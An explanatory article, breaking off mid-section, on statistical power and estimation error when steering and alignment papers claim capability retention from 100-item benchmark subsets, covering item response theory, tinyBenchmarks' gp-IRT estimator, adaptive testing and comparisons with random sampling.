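# Statistical power and noise when alignment claims rest on small benchmark subsets

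## What a small benchmark subset is asked to prove

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a fixed way of marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many alignment papers use about a hundred questions from a benchmark of thousands, then conclude that a method works or that it did no harm. Statistical power is the chance that a measurement detects a real difference of a given size. How much a hundred questions can establish depends on the size of the effect and on exactly what the paper claims.

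In a typical case, a team alters a model so that it refuses dangerous requests more reliably, then checks whether the change weakened its other abilities. The team asks the model the same 100 general-knowledge questions before and after the change, and it gets 66 right before and 65 after. The team reports that general ability is intact. That may well be true, but the team could also have seen these scores if the model had lost several points of ability and happened to get questions that suited it.

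An *item* is one benchmark question together with the score a given model earns on it. Most items are scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some allow partial credit. The model's overall score is the average across items. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a common choice for checks like this one, has about 14,000 multiple-choice items in 57 subjects. All of them together are the *full benchmark*, and the 100 that the team ran are a *subset*.

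### Steering, and why the questions are so few

The alteration in many of these papers is *steering*, which means editing a model's activations while it runs. As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways of adapting a trained model by what they change. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine what every layer computes. Prompting changes only the input text. Steering changes the activations and leaves the weights and input text as they are.

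The researcher usually picks a concept, such as truthfulness, and finds a vector for it, for instance the difference between the activations that truthful and deceptive prompts produce. The researcher then adds that vector, at a chosen strength, to the activations at certain layers while the model generates text. Removing the vector returns the model to its original state.

A steering vector meant to affect refusal may also disturb whatever else the model represents in the same layers. *Does Steering Break Your Model* (2026) lists earlier work that found steered models lost coherence, or lost capability as they gained the desired behaviour. Ostermann and colleagues therefore count "specificity" among the marks of a good method, meaning that general capabilities suffer little or not at all. The claim that a method meets this criterion is a claim of *capability retention*, and it usually rests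 on benchmark scores.

Full benchmarks are expensive to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of more than 4,000 GPU hours, or over $10,000 in fees, to evaluate one model on HELM, a broad suite of tests from Stanford. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a range of $85 to $10,926 in fees for the models in the original HELM paper. These costs recur each time a model is evaluated. The same article notes that the Pythia project released 2,464 snapshots of models in training, and that evaluating all of them could cost more than the training did.

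Steering research requires many benchmark answers because each setting has to be tested separately. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations in a plane instead of adding a vector, and tests every angle in steps of ten degrees. With 36 angles for each of six models, there were 216 steered versions to score. Each was scored on six 100-item subsets from tinyBenchmarks, which were selected with the help of a statistical model, for a total of about 130,000 answers. Testing all 216 versions on the full MMLU alone would have required three million.

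Other papers limit their evaluations differently. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) uses the first five questions of each MMLU subject, 285 in all, and tests vectors for only three of its nine steering tasks, citing limits on computation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) measures MMLU over a range of steering strengths but leaves out three models for the same reason. A subset is often a sensible choice because it lets a team test 36 angles with the computation it would otherwise need for one, though each angle is measured less precisely.

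### Three things a score can stand for

The 65% in the opening case is the share of these 100 items that the altered model got right. It was counted directly, so it describes that run without any statistical inference. However, a model that picks its words with some randomness may answer a few items differently on another run.

Readers usually take the subset score to be the share of all 14,000 items that the model would have got right. The two can differ because of which items were chosen. If the team drew its 100 items at random, the difference is due to chance. For example, the draw may contain a few too many questions that the model happens to know. If the team used a selection method, the error also depends on the method's assumptions, typically that a new model will find the same questions hard that earlier models did. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that one such method, which groups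 items by the pattern of models that got them right, can be unreliable for a model specialised to one domain. It might also be unreliable for a steered model, since the earlier models were ordinary ones. Running all 14,000 items removes this error.

"General ability" is broader still, covering how the model would do on all questions of this kind, including unwritten ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of possible questions. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, likewise describes a 200-item coding benchmark as one draw from the space of all coding problems, and notes that another draw would rank models somewhat differently. A score on the full benchmark is therefore still an estimate of general ability, with its own sampling error that running every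 item does not remove.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two larger quantities "benchmark accuracy", for the fixed set, and "generalized accuracy", for the wider population. The choice between them can change the result of a comparison between models. In the comparison accompanying *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy on a set of hard science questions but not in generalized accuracy.

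MMLU has 14,000 items, so chance adds little error in the second step, from those items to the super-population. But the super-population is a supposition, as Miller acknowledges, and nobody drew MMLU at random from everything a person might ask. If its questions lean towards textbook facts, the score will be biased the same way, and sampling more items from MMLU won't reveal the bias. A claim of capability retention needs both steps, and tinyBenchmarks addresses only the first, from 100 items to 14,000, with an average error of about two points.

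### Noise, explained with a coin

Reinhart (2015) explains power in *Statistics Done Wrong* using a coin that may be rigged, and the same example also works for explaining the other terms.

A fair coin flipped 100 times gives exactly 50 heads less than a tenth of the time. Over many rounds of 100 flips, the count typically misses 50 by about 5. This typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, over repeated samples, is the *standard error*. About 95% of rounds end with between 40 and 60 heads, so we could call a coin rigged if its count falls outside that range. This rule would wrongly flag a fair coin about one time in twenty, and each such error is a *false positive*. A count outside the range is "statistically significant", which means that a fair coin would seldom produce it, but any bias may still be too small to matter.

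If the coin is rigged to land heads 60% of the time, the *effect size*, meaning the size of the difference one hopes to detect, is 10 percentage points. *Power* is the probability that the rule catches an effect of that size. With 100 flips it is only about one half, so the rigged coin passes about half the time. With 1,000 flips, a fair coin nearly always stays between 46.9% and 53.1% heads, and the rigged coin has almost no chance of passing. Ten times as many flips narrowed the range only to about a third of its width.

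Suppose, finally, that 100 flips give 58 heads. The rule doesn't classify the coin as biased. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions, and here it runs from roughly 48% to 68%. That range includes 50%, the rate for a fair coin, but it also includes 65%, so 100 flips were too few to tell whether the coin is fair. "The coin is fair" would be a poor summary of this result.

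Benchmark items are only partly like coin flips. Some are harder than others, and a before-and-after check gives the same items to both versions of the model. Comparing the versions item by item usually removes part of the noise. A steering paper with 100 items may therefore have more statistical power than a coin-flip calculation would give, so its power should be calculated separately.

### A level, a difference and an absence

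"The model scores 66%" is a claim about a *level*. It requires a subset that represents the larger set and an interval around the number. The choice of items affects this kind of claim the most, because a subset that is four points too easy raises the score by the full four points.

"Method A beats method B" is a claim about the difference between their scores. If both methods are tested on the same items, an easy subset raises both scores, and much of the error cancels in the difference. The claim therefore needs a confidence interval for the difference, because separate intervals for each score can overlap even when the item-by-item comparison leaves little doubt.

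Readers who are told that one model "beats" another also usually assume more than a higher average, which is all the score establishes. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined the top models on ten public leaderboards and tested whether each model with the highest average had a lead that was more than trivial relative to the variation between tasks, won on most tasks, and stayed ahead when a few datasets were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one of these tests. Oh's cut-offs are conventions, and a model that fails one of them may still be the better model.

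With too few benchmark items, noise can hide a real difference. That hurts a researcher trying to show an improvement, but it helps one hoping to show that nothing was lost. With only five questions, for example, the standard exact two-sided test on paired answers can never find a significant loss at the usual threshold of one in twenty. Even if the model went from five right answers to none, chance alone would give a result that lopsided one time in sixteen.

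For decades, medical researchers have mistaken a failure to detect a difference for evidence that there is none. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Statistics notes*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a reported calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting a clinically important difference if one existed, about the same as the test's false positive rate. The investigators declared the treatments equally effective, even though their confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

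Reinhart tells a similar story from road safety. After Virginia allowed right turns at red lights, accidents at 20 intersections rose from 308 to 337, a statistically insignificant increase, and the state's highway commissioner wrote to the governor that he could see no significant hazard. Later studies with more data found that cars were hitting 60% more pedestrians in accidents involving right turns.

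A non-significant result can mean that no meaningful difference exists, or that there was too little data to show one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, recommend a test that separates the two. The researcher first names the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything that large. A small study will often fail this test, and DPAG, the Oxford department where Tomek works, says the honest answer is then "inconclusive". The team with 66 and 65 would have to decide how many points of lost ability it would accept, then show that the interval around the one-point drop does not reach that number.

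Vu and Nguyen conclude that steering "effectively preserves benchmark accuracies", which is a claim that there was no meaningful loss across 216 steered versions and six question sets. Their check was able to detect damage in one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which lost accuracy on all six benchmarks over a wide range of steering angles. A drop on six separate question sets is unlikely to be luck. They also found that steered models often scored higher than the unsteered original. There is no obvious reason why making a model refuse more or less should improve its school mathematics, so some of those gains are probably noise, and noise that large could just as easily hide a loss.

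## How item response theory picks and scores a subset

Vu and Nguyen scored their 216 steered models on 100-item subsets built with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models used in exams such as the SAT and GRE. IRT uses a test-taker's ability and a few properties of an item to predict whether the test-taker will pass it. Maia Polo and colleagues treat language models as the test-takers and use IRT both to choose the 100 items and to estimate the full-benchmark score from the answers. A team can easily use their items without their scoring, but it then gets a different estimate, which their accuracy figures don't cover.

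### From past answers to item parameters

The method starts from a table of past answers, with one row per item, one column per model and a score of 1 or 0 in each cell. In January 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues filled this table from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that combined MMLU with five other benchmarks, about 29,000 items in all. They dropped models that scored below 30% on MMLU and chose 395 of the rest, spaced evenly from weak to strong. They used about three quarters of these as *calibration models*, whose answers determine the subset, and kept the others for testing.

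If the same models pass two items and the rest fail both, running one item gives most of the information the other would. One could therefore group items by comparing their rows of results directly, but the team warns that this can be unreliable for specialised models. Their preferred method first uses IRT to compress each row from almost 300 entries to at most 16 numbers.

In its simplest form, the two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that a model passes an item as

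$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

Here θ is the model's *ability*, d is the item's *difficulty* and a is its *discrimination*. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes the item half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it passes 73% of the time when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. If its ability is one unit below, those figures become 27% and 12%. An item with high discrimination therefore separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it.

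A single ability is crude for a benchmark that mixes law with algebra, so Maia Polo and colleagues give each model several:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha \cdot \theta + \beta}}$$

Now θ is a list of abilities, and α is a list of the same length that shows how much the item draws on each one. The product α·θ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A larger β makes the item harder. With one ability, α is a and β is a times d, which gives back the first formula.

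The fitting software estimates the abilities and item parameters that make the recorded table plausible. The team tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept whichever number gave the best predictions of answers left out of the fit. The fitted abilities have no labels, so none of them has to match a subject such as law or algebra.

### Anchor items and their weights

After the fit, each item is a point whose coordinates are its α and β. K-means clustering then places 100 centres among the points, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The item nearest each centre becomes the *anchor item* for its cluster, and its weight is the share of the benchmark's items in that cluster. MMLU needs a small correction because its official score counts all 57 subjects equally, although some have more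 questions than others.

Suppose a benchmark has ten items in three clusters, with six easy items, three medium ones and one hard one. The subset has one anchor item from each cluster, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that passes only the easy anchor has a plain average of 33% and a weighted score of 60%. If the anchors represent their clusters well, the model would have passed six of the ten items, so the weighted score is correct.

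Clustering spreads the anchors over the different kinds of item, however common each kind is. There is therefore no reason to expect a plain average over the anchors to match the full-benchmark score, even if the clusters are perfect. A plain average can also distort a before-and-after comparison because it weights all anchors equally, whereas newly failing an anchor that stands for 400 other items should lower the score more than newly failing one that stands for 40.

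How much this matters depends on how uneven the weights are. Maia Polo and colleagues found that the weights in tinyMMLU, the released 100-item version of MMLU, were considerably more even than the weights from clustering the raw rows. They credit the evenness with making the subset more robust for unusual models.

Teams that build their own subsets don't always follow the preferred version. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) re-ran the procedure with 100 clusters and 10 abilities, but clustered the raw table of answers and used IRT only for scoring. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "tinyBenchmarks" alone how a team chose its items.

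### Filling in the answers nobody collected

To evaluate a new model, the researcher runs it on the 100 anchors. The weighted anchor score comes directly from its answers. The second estimate, performance-IRT (p-IRT), also covers the items the model wasn't run on.

The calculation holds the item parameters fixed and finds the abilities that make the 100 observed answers most likely, which is the same computation as a logistic regression. It then puts those abilities into the IRT formula to get a pass probability for each of the roughly 13,900 MMLU items outside the subset. The p-IRT score averages the real answers and the predicted probabilities over all N items of the full benchmark:

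$$\text{p-IRT} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{items run}} y_i + \sum_{\text{items not run}} \hat{p}_i\right)$$

Suppose the 100 items in the opening case, of which the model got 66 right, were anchor items. If the model's predicted probabilities average 64% over the other 13,900 items, its expected total is 66 plus 8,896, or 64.0% of 14,000. The 100 real answers cover less than 1% of the items in that sum, so they affect the result almost entirely through the abilities fitted from them.

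The weighted anchor score tends to have little systematic error if the clusters are sound, but it is noisy because it uses only 100 answers. The p-IRT score is less noisy, especially when the abilities are estimated from answers to several benchmarks, but it ignores the anchor weights. If the IRT model describes the new model badly, the p-IRT score is also biased, and running more items does not remove that bias.

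Maia Polo and colleagues therefore mix the two in what they call generalized p-IRT, or gp-IRT. Their plots label it "IRT++".

$$\text{gp-IRT} = \lambda \times \text{weighted anchor score} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{p-IRT}$$

$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2/n + b^2}$$

In the second formula, n is the number of items run, σ² is the variance of a typical calibration model's scores across items, and b is the typical error of the IRT predictions. For a random subset, σ²/n is the squared standard error of the plain average. The mixing weight λ gives more weight to the real answers when past IRT predictions were poor, and more to the predictions when the subset is small and noisy.

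For anchor items, the team divides σ² by 4. This amounts to assuming that clustering halves the standard error, so 100 anchors give as precise an estimate as 400 random items. The team chose this default without deriving it, and later tests against random sampling provide evidence on whether it is too generous.

Suppose σ² is 0.2, the variance for a model that gets about 72% of items right. Let n be 100 and b be 0.03, meaning the IRT predictions typically miss by three points. Then σ²/4n is 0.0005 and b² is 0.0009, so λ is 0.0009/0.0014, or about 0.64, and roughly a third of the reported score comes from the IRT model's predictions. With 400 anchors, λ would rise to 0.88. With 100 random items, the variance would be σ²/n instead of σ²/4n, and λ would fall to 0.31.

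If the model in the opening case had a weighted anchor score of 68%, its gp-IRT score would be 0.64 × 68 plus 0.36 × 64, or 66.6%. The same 100 answers give 66%, 68%, 64% or 66.6%, depending on the estimator. Many reported differences between a model and its steered version are no larger than these, so a table that mixes estimators could show an effect where there is none.

### Where the mixing weight comes from

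Maia Polo and colleagues estimate b by splitting the calibration models into two groups and fitting the IRT model on the first. They then estimate the second group's abilities from half of the items, predict those models' scores on the other half, and average the absolute errors. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses much the same procedure. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which applies gp-IRT to an AI agent under continuing development, takes both σ² and b from the agent's earlier runs.

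So λ depends on how well IRT predicted earlier models, not on anything about the new model. For a steered model, the relevant b would be the error of IRT predictions on steered models. If steering changes which questions a model finds hard, that error could be well above three points, and the formula would still give the predictions a third of the weight. Because those predictions follow the answer patterns of ordinary models, they could pull a damaged model's score back towards what an ordinary model of similar ability would get, and so hide some of the damage. The 2024 tests included no steered models, so they can't show whether this happens.

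### What the software returns

Maia Polo and colleagues distribute a Python package that does the scoring. According to its documentation, the user passes the 100 item scores and the benchmark's name to `tb.evaluate`. The function returns the weighted anchor score, labelled `irt`, and the two estimates described above, `pirt` and `gpirt`, but not the plain average.

In the documentation's MMLU example, the function returns 0.5378 for `irt`, 0.5394 for `pirt` and 0.5386 for `gpirt`. The `gpirt` value is exactly halfway between the other two, which implies a λ of one half. About half of a gp-IRT score on tinyMMLU is therefore prediction, somewhat more than in the worked example.

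The 100 "answers" in that example are random coin flips, used to show how to call the function. A real model that passes half of the anchors will mostly pass the easier ones, while coin flips are equally likely to pass easy and hard ones. The function still returns a normal-looking score. The example output includes no standard error or measure of how well the answers fit the IRT model, so a researcher with an unusual model has to check the fit separately.

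A reader can often tell from the scores which estimator a paper used. With 100 right-or-wrong items, a plain average is always a whole percentage, while the package's estimates usually aren't. If a paper reports scores to one decimal place and they all end in .0, they are almost certainly plain averages.

According to the package's documentation, the team recommends estimating a model's abilities from its answers on all six leaderboard benchmarks together, but they generated tinyMMLU separately, and the released subsets don't support joint estimation. Someone using tinyMMLU has to estimate several abilities from 100 answers, which makes p-IRT noisier than it could be.

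### The original validation

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method by comparing its estimates with held-out models' actual scores on the full benchmarks. They split the 395 leaderboard models once at random and once by date, holding out the newest quarter because people mostly want to score models newer than the calibration set. They also tested the method on 30 models from HELM and 100 from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges written answers.

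The best strategies had an average error of about two points on 100 items under both kinds of split. On MMLU with the random split, the gp-IRT estimate was within four points of the true score for 98 of the 99 held-out models, and the exception was extremely weak. That is a good result for less than 1% of the items, and it supports using the subset to place an ordinary model on a leaderboard.

The documentation for the package gives average errors on the held-out models for each benchmark. In percentage points, they are:

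| Benchmark | Weighted anchors | p-IRT | gp-IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged answers) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

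The paper reports that gp-IRT always matched or improved on the weighted anchor score, but in its table the anchors alone did better on two of the seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and AlpacaEval. This may be because the team built five versions of each subset from different random seeds and released the one whose weighted anchor score had the lowest error on the held-out models. The errors in the table also come from held-out models, so they are probably a little too low, especially for the anchor score.

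Behind these averages, the errors vary a good deal between models. On MMLU, gp-IRT's errors average 1.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, so an error of three points is not unusual.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to the case of a steered model. They estimated MMLU scores for 40 models that others had fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology or finance. Such models tend to be strong in a few subjects and relatively weak elsewhere. Anchors chosen from the raw rows became clearly less accurate on these models, while anchors chosen with IRT lost only a little accuracy. The IRT method can therefore tolerate some change in which questions a model finds hard. But adding a refusal vector is a very different intervention from fine-tuning for biology, so this result doesn't guarantee that the method will work on steered models.

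Maia Polo and colleagues warn of larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, and for models much more capable than those in the calibration set. The split by date was a mild test of the second problem, since the recent models in the MMLU test all came out between 30 December and 18 January. The researchers recommend periodically updating the items and parameters with newer models. The released subsets were last updated between April and July 2024, according to the tinyBenchmarks page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A 2026 paper that uses them relies on calibration models from January 2024 or earlier.

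### Choosing the next question as the test goes on

A fixed subset gives every model the same questions, including some that are far too easy or too hard to be informative about that model. Adaptive testing picks each question based on the model's answers so far. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to language models using the simple IRT model with one ability.

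They choose items by *Fisher information*, which measures how much an answer to an item is expected to narrow down the model's ability. An item is informative if its pass probability changes steeply with ability, relative to the randomness of a single answer. In the two-parameter logistic model, the slope of the pass probability is aP(1 − P) and the variance of one answer is P(1 − P). Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

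$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

An item's information value is largest, at a²/4, when the model has an even chance of passing it. The value is near zero when the model is almost certain to pass or fail.

Information adds up over items, and the total determines how precise the ability estimate is. The standard error is approximately one divided by the square root of the total, as Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, which applies the method to safety benchmarks. If 100 items with a discrimination of 1 all match the model's ability, the total information is 25 and the standard error is 0.2. If every item is three units too easy, the total falls to 4.5 and the standard error rises to 0.47.

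Suppose the current estimate of a model's ability is 0 and three items remain. One is easy (difficulty −2, discrimination 1.5), one matches the estimate but discriminates poorly (difficulty 0, discrimination 0.8), and one is fairly hard (difficulty 1, discrimination 1.5). Their information values are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.34, so the procedure selects the hard one. If the model fails it and the estimate drops to −1, the easy item's value rises to 0.34 and the middle item's falls to 0.14, so the easy item comes next. The procedure repeats this cycle until it reaches its question limit or the standard error is small enough.

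In one run, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 items for a model early in training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed number of items would have been too many early on or too few later.

In their main experiment, Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item parameters to 102 calibration models, then tested training snapshots of six other models. They measured how much each model's score fluctuated between snapshots, relative to its overall gain. With 100 items per benchmark, this figure was 6.1 for adaptive testing, 19.8 for random items with ordinary accuracy, and 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) had already found extra variance during training with both the weighted anchor score and gp-IRT, although it confirmed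 that gp-IRT is the more accurate of the two. Hofmann and colleagues also tested how well scores on one benchmark predicted the ranking of models on a related one. On that test, tinyBenchmarks did much better than random items and nearly as well as adaptive testing.

The jumpiness matters for steering research because consecutive snapshots are nearly the same model, as are a model and its lightly steered version. A subset can rank hundreds of varied models well and still be poor at detecting a small change in one of them.

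Adaptive testing also largely avoids faulty questions. Strong models usually get a mislabelled item "wrong" as often as weak ones do, so the item discriminates poorly and has low information value. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled MMLU items in an adaptive set of 100, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

The method still depends on its calibration models. Items that none of them passed all get the same maximum difficulty in the fit. A stronger new model will quickly reach these items, which the IRT model can't rank by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regular refitting, as the tinyBenchmarks team did.

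Adaptive testing also makes it harder to compare a model before and after steering. The test produces an ability estimate, which doesn't translate directly into a percentage of questions answered correctly, and the two versions may answer different items. The researcher then can't compare them question by question, and comparing their abilities is valid only if the same item parameters hold for both versions. One remedy is to select items based on the original model's answers and then give the steered version the same items.

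## How far subset scores stray from full-benchmark scores

Maia Polo and colleagues' average error of about two points on 100 items should be compared with that of the simplest alternative, which is to draw 100 items at random and take the plain average. For a model that would get 65% of a large benchmark right, random sampling misses the true score by 3.8 points on average. Selecting items and scoring them with IRT is worth the extra work if its error is reliably smaller, and several teams have tested whether it is.

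### A random sample plus a regression

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods for estimating a model's full-benchmark score from a subset of items. They tested the methods on 19 benchmarks, using full sets of answers from 83 to 448 models per benchmark. In each trial, they put a random three quarters of the models in the calibration group. They gave each method 50 answers from each remaining model and measured how far its estimate fell from the model's full-benchmark score. They ran 100 trials per benchmark, then repeated the experiment with 100 and 200 answers per model.

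One of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It draws items at random, then uses ridge regression to fit a formula that predicts a model's full-benchmark score by giving each item a weight. The formula is fitted to calibration models, whose answers on those items and full scores are already known. Ridge regression keeps the weights small so that the formula doesn't merely memorise the calibration models. The same formula then predicts a new model's full score from its answers to the chosen items.

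With 50 items, the plain average of a random sample was off by 4.8 points. Adding the regression cut the error to 2.9, while gp-IRT, the mixed estimator from tinyBenchmarks, had an error of 3.3. Choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets lowered the regression's error only slightly, to 2.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the formula matters much more than the choice of items.

Their results also help test gp-IRT's default, which treats 100 anchor items as equal to 400 random ones. When they chose 100 anchors by clustering the raw answers and scored them with cluster weights, the average error was 4.0 points, worse than the 3.3 for 100 random items. The IRT-based anchors in tinyBenchmarks do better. Their documented error on MMLU is 2.4 points, which is probably a little understated and is about what 250 random items would give. On HellaSwag, the same calculation gives more than 400 random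 items. The default is therefore optimistic for MMLU but not unreasonable.

### When the new model is stronger

People often use benchmarks to evaluate models that are better than existing ones. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues calibrated each method on the weakest half of the models and tested it on the top 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points for 100-item subsets.

| Method | New models similar to calibration models | New models stronger |
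|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Random items, regression | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Anchors from raw answers, weighted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| p-IRT | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| gp-IRT | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The regression went from joint best among these five to worst by a wide margin. Its error fell only from 13.6 points with 50 items to 11.1 with 200. Extra items reduce noise, but this error is mostly bias. The regression was fitted only to weak models, and ridge regression pulls predictions towards the scores in its training data.

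The IRT estimators did far better, but they no longer beat the plain average. Only one of the ten alternatives to that average still beat it on stronger models, at 2.8 points. That method corrects its predictions with the new model's real answers.

Zhang and colleagues also state that a plain random average with twice as many items beats every method, even when the new models are similar, but their own averages for similar models contradict this. Random sampling with 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, while the regression with 50 items had an error of 2.9. gp-IRT did about as well as random sampling with twice as many items. Its error with 50 items equalled that of random sampling with 100, and its error with 100 equalled that of random sampling with 200.

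The column of the table that applies to a steering paper depends on which model the paper steers. The calibration models in tinyBenchmarks came from a January 2024 leaderboard. A small open model from 2026 may still score within their range, but a large one probably won't.

### Why one unlucky draw moves every score

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 70 benchmarks. The researchers re-ran the tinyBenchmarks procedure on each benchmark and scored it with gp-IRT. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with that of a plain average over randomly chosen items when each method runs 2%, 10% or 20% of the items.

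| Benchmarks | Method | 2% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 text | Random | 7.37 | 3.17 | 2.11 |
| | tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 2.26 |
| 16 with images | Random | 6.89 | 2.94 | 1.96 |
| | tinyBenchmarks | 7.58 | 2.88 | 2.11 |
| 10 agent tasks | Random | 13.32 | 5.48 | 3.65 |
| | tinyBenchmarks | 13.10 | 5.96 | 3.80 |

The two methods perform almost equally. But Ling and colleagues gave every fitted method only five calibration models, whereas Maia Polo and colleagues used almost 300. Five models provide little information about which items resemble each other, so the table shows how the methods compare when past answers are scarce. It doesn't show whether the released tinyBenchmarks subsets are better than random ones.

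The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of questions. A 2% subset of MMLU has 281 items, while a 2% subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, has two. Small benchmarks like Terminal-Bench help explain the large errors for agents.

Ling and colleagues also worked out why scores on random subsets are usually close to full-benchmark scores but occasionally very far off. Language models tend to fail the same items, probably because they share architectures and training text. If a random subset contains too many items that most models pass, nearly every model's score is too high. The *common shift* is the average error across all tested models, and it is positive for an easy subset and negative for a hard one.

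Let N be the number of items in the full benchmark, n the number in the subset, and M the number of models tested. Let σ be the standard deviation of one model's scores across items, and ρ the average correlation between two models' item scores. A ρ of 0 means that knowing which items one model fails is no help in guessing which items another fails, and a ρ of 1 means that they fail exactly the same ones. If all models have the same σ and all pairs the same ρ, the standard deviation of the common shift over random draws is

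$$s = c\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}$$

When the subset is a small part of the benchmark, c is close to 1/√n, so cσ is roughly the ordinary standard error for a single model. The square root accounts for averaging over several models. Each model's error has a part of its own and a part it shares with the others. The individual parts tend to cancel as M grows, which is why (1 − ρ) is divided by M. Averaging does not reduce the shared part, so s approaches cσ√ρ as M grows, and only running more items will reduce it further.

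Suppose 100 random items come from a benchmark of 14,000, each model gets about 65% right, and ρ is 0.4. Then s is 4.8 points for one model, 3.2 for ten, and 3.0 for a hundred. Adding more models would not bring it below 3.0.

The average size of the models' errors can't be smaller than the common shift. With s at 3.0, the shift exceeds six points in about one draw in twenty, and the models' scores are then off by more than six points on average. Ling and colleagues also derive the most common average error, which is about 3.1 points for a hundred models in this example. Most draws are therefore better than the overall average of 3.8, which a few bad draws pull up.

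Researchers who test many models on one subset can't tell from the scores alone whether the subset is unrepresentative, because the scores may still look consistent with each other. Steered versions of a single model are presumably even more alike than separate models. If ρ were 0.9, the common shift for 36 steering angles would be 4.5 points, barely less than for one angle. This shift would largely cancel in comparisons between the angles but would affect any claim about how well the steered models do on the full benchmark.

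BestRand, a method proposed by Ling and colleagues, is designed to avoid unrepresentative subsets. It picks a random pool four times the size of the subset and runs five inexpensive "probe" models on it. It then draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool and keeps the one where the probes' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. A subset that is too easy for the probes is likely to be too easy for other models, so this selection removes part of the error that models share. On the text benchmarks, with subsets of 10% of the items, BestRand lowered the average error from 3.17 to 2.67 points. The gain is modest, but it comes mostly from eliminating the worst subsets.

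### Choosing the most informative items

Some methods select the items with the highest Fisher information instead of anchor items. Two studies from 2026 suggest caution when the subset is fixed.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, used the answers of 12 models to 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. The study selected between 50 and 1,000 items by Fisher information, ranked the models by plain accuracy on those items, and compared that ranking with the one from all the items. With 100 items, the usual version of Fisher information put about 16% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10% for random items. A new version, which allows for uncertainty about each item's difficulty, put 9% in the wrong order, compared with 8% for a separate set of random draws. Neither version reliably beat random selection at any subset size.

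Subset scores stray from full-benchmark scores partly because an item's Fisher information depends on the model's ability, so a fixed subset can't suit every model. At the strongest model's ability level, 88% of the items had almost no Fisher information by the usual criterion.

Mandujano Reyes attributes the result to the reference ranking, which came from the same fitted IRT model as the item parameters, and argues that almost any reasonable subset could recover it. That may be right. The reference ranking is also uncertain, since the study could confidently order only 2 of the 66 pairs of models. The study covered only 12 models, so its result is weak evidence against IRT selection.

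In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found a more serious problem for anyone who reports a percentage score. They tested about 100 models on translated versions of MMLU and of a set of school mathematics problems. For each language, and for each subject area in MMLU, they kept the half of the items with the highest Fisher information, then compared each model's plain accuracy on that half with its accuracy on the whole set.

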